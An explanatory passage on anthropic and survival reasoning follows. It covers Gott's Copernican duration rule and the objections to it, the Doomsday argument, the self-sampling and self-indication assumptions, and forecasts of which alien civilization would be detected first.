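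Gott instead starts with the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/T, and multiplies it by the age factor alone to get 1/T². The Jeffreys prior gives the same probability to every tenfold range of durations, such as 1 to 10 years and 10 to 100 years. With a prior of 1/T², each tenfold range is a tenth as likely as the one before it.

Both priors add up to infinity over all possible durations, but the posterior for something of known age does not. Olum objects that the Jeffreys prior remains unreasonable even with limits on the possible durations. Gott had suggested an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years. With that limit, the prior gives a newly built wall about a one in a million chance of lasting between 1 and 100,000 years.

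Caves accepts the 1/T² prior when nobody can identify any time scale for the thing being predicted, but he thinks this is rare. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. Caves argues that a human lifetime is relevant to an institution's survival. A constant hazard rate with a mean life of 60 years reduces the chance to 13%, and a hazard rate that falls with age but keeps the 60-year scale gives about 30%. These models are only illustrations, but they show how much the forecast depends on assumptions other than age.

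The economist John Quiggin (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, adds that even limited prior information strongly affects the prediction when the only data point is one age. For example, space agencies schedule missions years ahead, which makes a very early end to spaceflight less likely than Gott's rule implies. Statisticians who study unemployment estimate the distribution of durations from many spells that have not yet ended, rather than assuming a distribution and applying it to a single age.

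### Monton and Kierland's replies

Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend much of Gott's conclusion. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been erupting for 10 minutes and another that has been erupting for 10 years. Most people would expect the second to continue for longer. Monton and Kierland think this is reasonable and give three replies to the cancellation argument.

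Their main reply is that the Jeffreys prior may already describe things now in progress. Caves and Olum apply it to all geysers, past, present and future, and then multiply it by T. But if the visitor's initial beliefs are about the geysers erupting now, they already include the factor T. If those beliefs also favour no particular time scale, the prior for geysers in progress is 1/T, and learning the age turns it into 1/T², as Gott's rule requires.

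This reply is mathematically sound, and Caves's own analysis agrees with it. Multiplying a prior of 1/T² for all geysers by T gives 1/T for those in progress, so the two descriptions are equivalent. The remaining dispute is about how often anyone is so ignorant of the time scale. Monton and Kierland concede that people usually know something relevant. For example, nobody should give a one-minute-old marriage a 50% chance of ending in the next minute.

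They also question the factor T, which assumes that things of the kind in question begin at times spread evenly over a long period. An observer may know otherwise. For example, if all the geysers that will ever exist are erupting now, finding one in progress does not favour a long eruption. Finally, they reply that the factor 1/T assumes an observer is equally likely to come across a geyser at any stage of its eruption. If people tend to notice eruptions early or late, age can again carry information that does not cancel.

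The replies about the two factors show that age can be informative in more situations than the cancellation argument implies. The formula 1/(1 + Y) still needs a suitable prior, however. Monton and Kierland argue more broadly that greater age often makes a longer future more likely, which does not depend on Gott's numbers. For example, a couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married a few weeks ago, though the forecast should be based on what is known about marriages.

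Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives a reply similar to their main one. He accepts the factor T when the prior comes from data on actual lifetimes. But he argues that when the time scale is unknown, the Jeffreys prior applies equally to things chosen at random and to things an observer is more likely to meet because of their size. This amounts to assuming that finding a thing in progress reveals nothing about the time scale for things of its kind, whereas under the cancellation argument, finding it in progress is evidence for a longer time scale.

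### Plays, world leaders and old dogs

On May 27, 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway. He used his 95% formula to predict that each would continue to run for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already had. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted limits. Gott also applied the formula to the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By July 2003, the predictions had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.6%, with one case undecided.

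Random sampling would produce about this success rate for any distribution of lifetimes, including one with only 2-year and 8-year lives. The results therefore suggest that the date was ordinary for plays and leaders, but they do not show that the formula is right at each age. Gott calculated that the formula would succeed for 96% of people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old than for the middle-aged.

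The intervals are also very wide, since the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott used constitutional rules and the records of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and Clinton served 2,795. Gott agrees that such data can give better forecasts, and recommends his formula for cases where no such data exist.

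The probabilities that the rule gives to long futures test it more strictly. By the end of November 1999, the musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and Caves noted that the rule gave it a 1 in 5 chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. It closed 285 days later. One closure can't refute the rule, which gave an 80% chance that the show would close within those 68.6 years. But in giving such long runs a substantial probability, the rule doesn't account for obvious limits, such as changes in taste and staff turnover.

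Olum examined the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Leaving aside a few exceptionally long runs, the density of running times T peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell roughly as 1/T^1.7. This is close to the 1/T² that Gott's rule assumes, which helps explain why the rule worked for established shows. On Olum's fit, a show past the peak has a 62% chance of running at least as long again, compared with 50% under the rule. The rule is less accurate for new shows. Under the rule, a show that has been open for 4 days has a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but the figure from Olum's data is 78%. Few of the shows on Gott's list were that new.

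Caves tested the rule on things chosen for their age. In December 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department. Six were more than ten years old, and he offered Gott a bet on whether each of these would live to twice its age. Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that did and lose $1,000 for each that did not. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance, so he could expect to gain $3,000. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". Caves reports that all six dogs had died by mid-2008 and that none had reached twice its 1999 age.

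Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog from the list, or to all 24 together, but not to a subset of the oldest, which are special by definition. He is right if the rule is treated as an average over things in progress. But his reply also rules out applying the formula to a particular dog just because its age is known, and Gott had made forecasts of that kind for the Berlin Wall, *Nature* and himself. The bet is weaker evidence about things with no known time scale, because everyone involved knew roughly how long dogs live.

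## Observers as a size-weighted sample: the Doomsday argument and its critics

Observers can also form a size-biased sample, because situations with more people in them supply more of the observations. The average driver is on a busier road than average, for example, simply because busy roads have more drivers. The Doomsday argument applies similar reasoning to everyone who will ever live, and concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. One popular reply gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate.

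### Drivers in the slower lane

Many drivers suspect that the next lane is moving faster than theirs. Bostrom (2000) argued in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* that they are usually right. Slow cars travel closer together than fast ones, so the slow lane usually holds more cars over the same distance. If a stretch of road has 8 cars in the slow lane and 2 in the fast lane, 80% of the drivers are next to a faster lane. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because every observation needs an observer in a suitable position.

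He was replying to Redelmeier and Tibshirani, who had explained the suspicion as an illusion. In *Are Those Other Drivers Really Going Faster?*, they point out that the next lane can seem faster even if both lanes have the same average speed, because drivers wrongly expect to spend as much time passing as being passed. A driver who passes 8 cars in 2 minutes, and is then passed by 8 cars in 8 minutes, has lost no ground overall but has spent 80% of the time being passed. The two explanations are compatible. Neither raises any philosophical difficulty, because all the drivers exist and anyone could count them.

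### The Carter–Leslie argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the Doomsday argument but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Bostrom explains it with two urns, one holding 10 numbered balls and the other a million. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin and draws ball 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 that the urn is the small one. The Doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, like the number on the ball.

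In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom considers two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be. The total is either 200 billion, with a prior of 5%, or 200 trillion, with a prior of 95%. People alive in the early 21st century have a birth rank of about 60 billion. If a person is equally likely to have any of the available ranks, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the small total to the large one = (5% × 1/200 billion) : (95% × 1/200 trillion) = 50 : 0.95

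The probability of the small total rises from 5% to about 98%.

Leslie emphasised that the argument only shifts probabilities. Someone who initially gave the small total a probability of 0.1% would raise it to 50%, and people could still improve their prospects by reducing the dangers. Gott's rule, applied to births instead of years, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births, but it does not use evidence about those dangers. Bostrom therefore prefers Leslie's version, although he thinks it also fails.

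### Two rules for a coin toss

The argument depends on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in their reference class. The reference class is the group of observers they count as comparable to themselves. Some critics add the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if they were true.

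Suppose a fair coin determines how many people will ever exist. Heads creates a small world of 2 people and tails a large world of 8. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows about the coin.

| What the person knows | Chance of the small world, SSA alone | Chance of the small world, SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they exist | 50% | 20% |
| They are in room 1 | 80% | 50% |
| They are in room 5 | 0% | 0% |

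Under SSA alone, your existence is no evidence about the coin. Finding yourself in room 1 then favours the small world by 4 to 1, because a person there has a 1 in 2 chance of being in that room, compared with 1 in 8 in the large world. The Doomsday argument uses the same reasoning. SIA begins by favouring the large world by 4 to 1, and learning the room number restores even odds.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) applies size-biased weighting to possible worlds instead of actual intervals, weighting each world by the number of people in it. Taking birth rank into account then restores even odds, which matches the cancellation in the objection to Gott's rule. With Bostrom's figures, SIA first reduces the chance of early extinction from 5% to 0.005%, and taking birth rank into account returns it to 5%. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, traces this reply to Dennis Dieks in 1992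 and credits Kopf, Krtous and Page with showing two years later that the cancellation is exact. He considers SIA an ad hoc device for avoiding the Doomsday argument.

### Olum's case for counting possible observers

Olum defends SIA by comparing two ways of recruiting people for an experiment from a large pool. In one, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to draw 2 or 8 subjects at random (Olum uses 10 and 1,000). A woman who finds that she has been chosen should favour 8, since that outcome made her selection four times as likely. In the other, the experimenter has promised to include her whatever the coin does. She then learns nothing about the coin from being chosen, and the odds stay even until she learns her room number. Olum expects everyone to agree about both cases, but people disagree about which one resembles coming into existence.

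Olum thinks it is the random draw. The experimenter can make the promise to at most 2 people, since heads leaves room for only 2, but after tails all 8 would have to reason as if they had received it. He also objects that the SSA answer changes abruptly. If tails creates 8 people and heads creates 2, 1 or 0, SSA gives heads a probability of 50%, 50% and 0%, whereas SIA gives it 20%, 11% and 0%. This objection is weaker, because a world without observers is a special case in which nobody could consider the question.

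SSA also seems to let people predict chance events from their consequences. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a 2024 article, describes a hypothetical device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Suppose survival would make the total number of humans a thousand times larger. Under SSA, people who know their birth rank should raise the probability they assign to a 47 from 2% to 95%, while under SIA it stays at 2%.

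Ćirković answers objections of this kind by distinguishing physical chances from reasonable beliefs. The device still has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a 47, and the argument concerns only what observers should believe. The 2024 article replies that the belief itself is unreasonable, since nobody should consider a number more likely because of what it would cause later. But SIA has a similar effect on beliefs about the past. It implies that if a run of royal flushes in a poker game a century ago would have made the population vastly larger, people alive today should be confident that the players got them. The article accepts this, arguing that past events, unlike future ones, can explain present evidence.

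### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a story used in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković's 2003 reply to Olum. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two that seem equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A simple experiment could decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother running it, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

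Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a refutation of SIA. Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion, provided the theories were equally probable before anyone counted observers. But he suggests that a theory's prior should perhaps fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. He compares this to an offer from a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, and they would still refuse if he promised ten million, so they must find larger promises less credible.

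In a second version of the story, the two theories describe universes of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers, so lowering the prior for large universes no longer helps. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe and loses when an experiment with a one in a million chance of giving a misleading result goes against him. He still thinks the crowded universe is a million times more likely, so he bets on it again. Olum could instead lower the prior in proportion to the number of observers, but that would cancel SIA and bring back the Doomsday argument.

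Bostrom and Ćirković reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument. They allow the reference class to change with what an observer knows. A person who has learned that she is in room 1 may exclude from her reference class people who know they are in other rooms. Each world has one person in room 1, so with this narrower class her room number does not favour either world.

The odds are then even both before and after she learns her room number, which the 2024 article argues is inconsistent. Before she looks, there is a 37.5% chance that she will find a number above 2 and rule out the small world. For the small world's probability after she looks to average the original 50%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, a number of 1 or 2 must raise it to 80%. Bostrom and Ćirković can reply that ordinary updating does not connect the two judgements, because the reference class has changed between them.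 They then need a reason for changing it besides avoiding the Doomsday argument.

SSA can also conflict with scientific evidence. In a thought experiment from the 2024 article, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived. Someone who accepted SSA and counted those people as comparable observers would have to doubt the finding, because being born after so many others would be very unlikely.

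### Why the renewal theorem cannot decide the matter

SIA uses the same weighting as the bus formula, but the mathematics of renewal processes does not show that SIA is correct. In the bus example, short and long gaps both occur, and 80% of the actual minutes fall in long gaps. After a single coin toss, only one of the two worlds exists, so there is no actual population with 80% of its people in the large world.

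Repeating the toss would create such a group. If 100 tosses produced 50 worlds of each kind, 100 people would live in small worlds and 400 in large ones, and each kind of world would have 50 people in room 1. Leslie and Olum agree that a person in this group should assign a probability of 80% to being in a large world, and 50% after finding that they are in room 1. Olum thinks the same probabilities should apply to a single toss, because otherwise people's probabilities would differ from the odds at which they should bet over many repetitions. Leslie denies that repetition is a guide when there is only one universe.

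Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, makes a similar distinction with two cellblocks, one holding 2 prisoners and the other 6. A prisoner who learns that he is in cell 2 is equally likely to be in either block, since each has one cell with that number. But if a warden picks a block at random and then a prisoner from it, and that prisoner comes from cell 2, the small block is three times as likely as the large one. Garisto concludes that there is no selection effect if all the possibilities are real, but that there generally is one if only some of them are. He therefore thinks that SIA gives the wrong answer when at most one of several theories can be true. This conclusion assumes, and Olum denies, that the world is selected the way the warden selects a block, without regard to how many people are in it.

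Other civilizations could also weaken the Doomsday argument. According to Olum, Bostrom accepts that the argument fails if the universe contains many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived, because their members form an actual population. Olum finds it strange that humanity's prospects should depend on civilizations too far away to affect it. The argument still has some effect if nobody knows what share of civilizations is long-lived. In Garisto's model, if large worlds hold 1,000 times as many people as small ones and every share of large worlds is equally likely, a low birth rank favours small worlds by a factor of about 6. If worlds must be either all small or all large, the factor is 1,000.

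### Conditioning on all of one's memories

The statistician Radford Neal tried to do without both assumptions. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he proposes that people should take into account everything they remember, treated as the fact that someone with exactly those memories exists. This removes the need for a reference class. In the coin toss, let ε be the tiny chance that any given person has a particular set of memories. Someone with those memories exists with probability about 2ε in the small world and 8ε in the large one, so the large world is again four times as likely. Once the memories include being in room 1, only one person in each world could have them, so the odds are even.

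Neal's method therefore gives the same answers as SSA with SIA. He accepts the philosopher's conclusion when the two theories differ only in how densely observers are spread, but thinks no clear conclusion follows when they differ in the size of the universe. He also limits the method to universes small enough that two people are unlikely to have identical memories. In an infinite universe, every possible set of memories might occur somewhere, whichever theory was true.

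Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, add back the step that Neal removed. They multiply the chance that a person with certain memories exists by the chance of selecting that person from everyone who exists. For the coin toss, this gives 2ε × 1/2 for the small world and 8ε × 1/8 for the large one. These are equal, but learning that the room is number 1 then favours the small world by 4 to 1. Their method agrees with SSA and keeps the Doomsday argument. They accept that, other things being equal, the last survivor of a catastrophe should lower her estimate of how many people had lived before her, but note that she would have much better evidence about the past.

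The two methods disagree sharply about life on other planets. Brewer and colleagues assume that the probability of life arising on a suitable planet is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range, down to some very small limit. Given this assumption, a person's existence alone makes it 99.9% certain under Neal's method that the probability is above 1 in 1,000. Brewer and colleagues' method treats the person's existence as evidence only against values so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that the crowded universe favoured by SIA seems to conflict with the failure to detect any other civilization. The conflict is not decisive, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the space in which signals might be found.

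### Forecasting first contact

Size-biased weighting is safer for forecasting which civilization humanity would detect first, if it ever detects one. This forecast is about civilizations that actually exist, so it does not need SIA. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) assumes that the chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to how long it produces detectable signs of technology, and that these lifetimes are exponentially distributed. The mean lifetime of detected civilizations is therefore twice the mean for all civilizations. Detection is equally likely at any point in a lifetime, so the mean age at detection doubles too.

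Whether a detected civilization would be older than ours also depends on the mean lifetime of civilizations, which nobody knows. Kipping and colleagues start with a broad prior for the mean, up to some maximum, and update it on the fact that humanity has lasted this long. A detected civilization is more likely to be older than ours than younger if that maximum is above about 2.7 times humanity's present age. With a maximum of 9.43 times that age, half of all civilizations would be older than ours if each were counted once, at a random point in its life. Weighting them by lifetime raises that share to 74%, by the paper's formula.

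Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential model is very simple. Their conclusion would reverse if long-lived civilizations became so hard to detect that they were less likely overall to be noticed than short-lived ones. The result also depends heavily on the prior, because humanity is the only known example and its lifetime is not over.

Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, weights civilizations by how conspicuous they are as well as how long they last. Giants make up less than 1% of all stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye, because they are bright enough to see from far away. A source 10,000 times brighter than another is visible from 100 times as far, and so throughout a million times the volume of space, which would make up for being bright for only a millionth of the time. For a civilization like ours, the brightest possible signal would be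 a global nuclear war. Kipping suggests that the first civilization detected will probably be unusually "loud", and perhaps in an unstable or final phase.

The two forecasts imply different searches. Kipping and colleagues expected pollution and similar signs of imbalance to be less useful, because a long-lived civilization could not sustain them. In a later paper, Kipping recommended watching the whole sky for brief events that known astrophysics cannot easily explain. The model in that paper does not show that loud phases occur. If every civilization were loud for a millionth of its lifetime, each would have to release more than about 1% of its lifetime energy in that phase for loud civilizations to dominate detections. At 0.1%, detections of quiet civilizations would outnumber those of loud ones by about 32 to 1.
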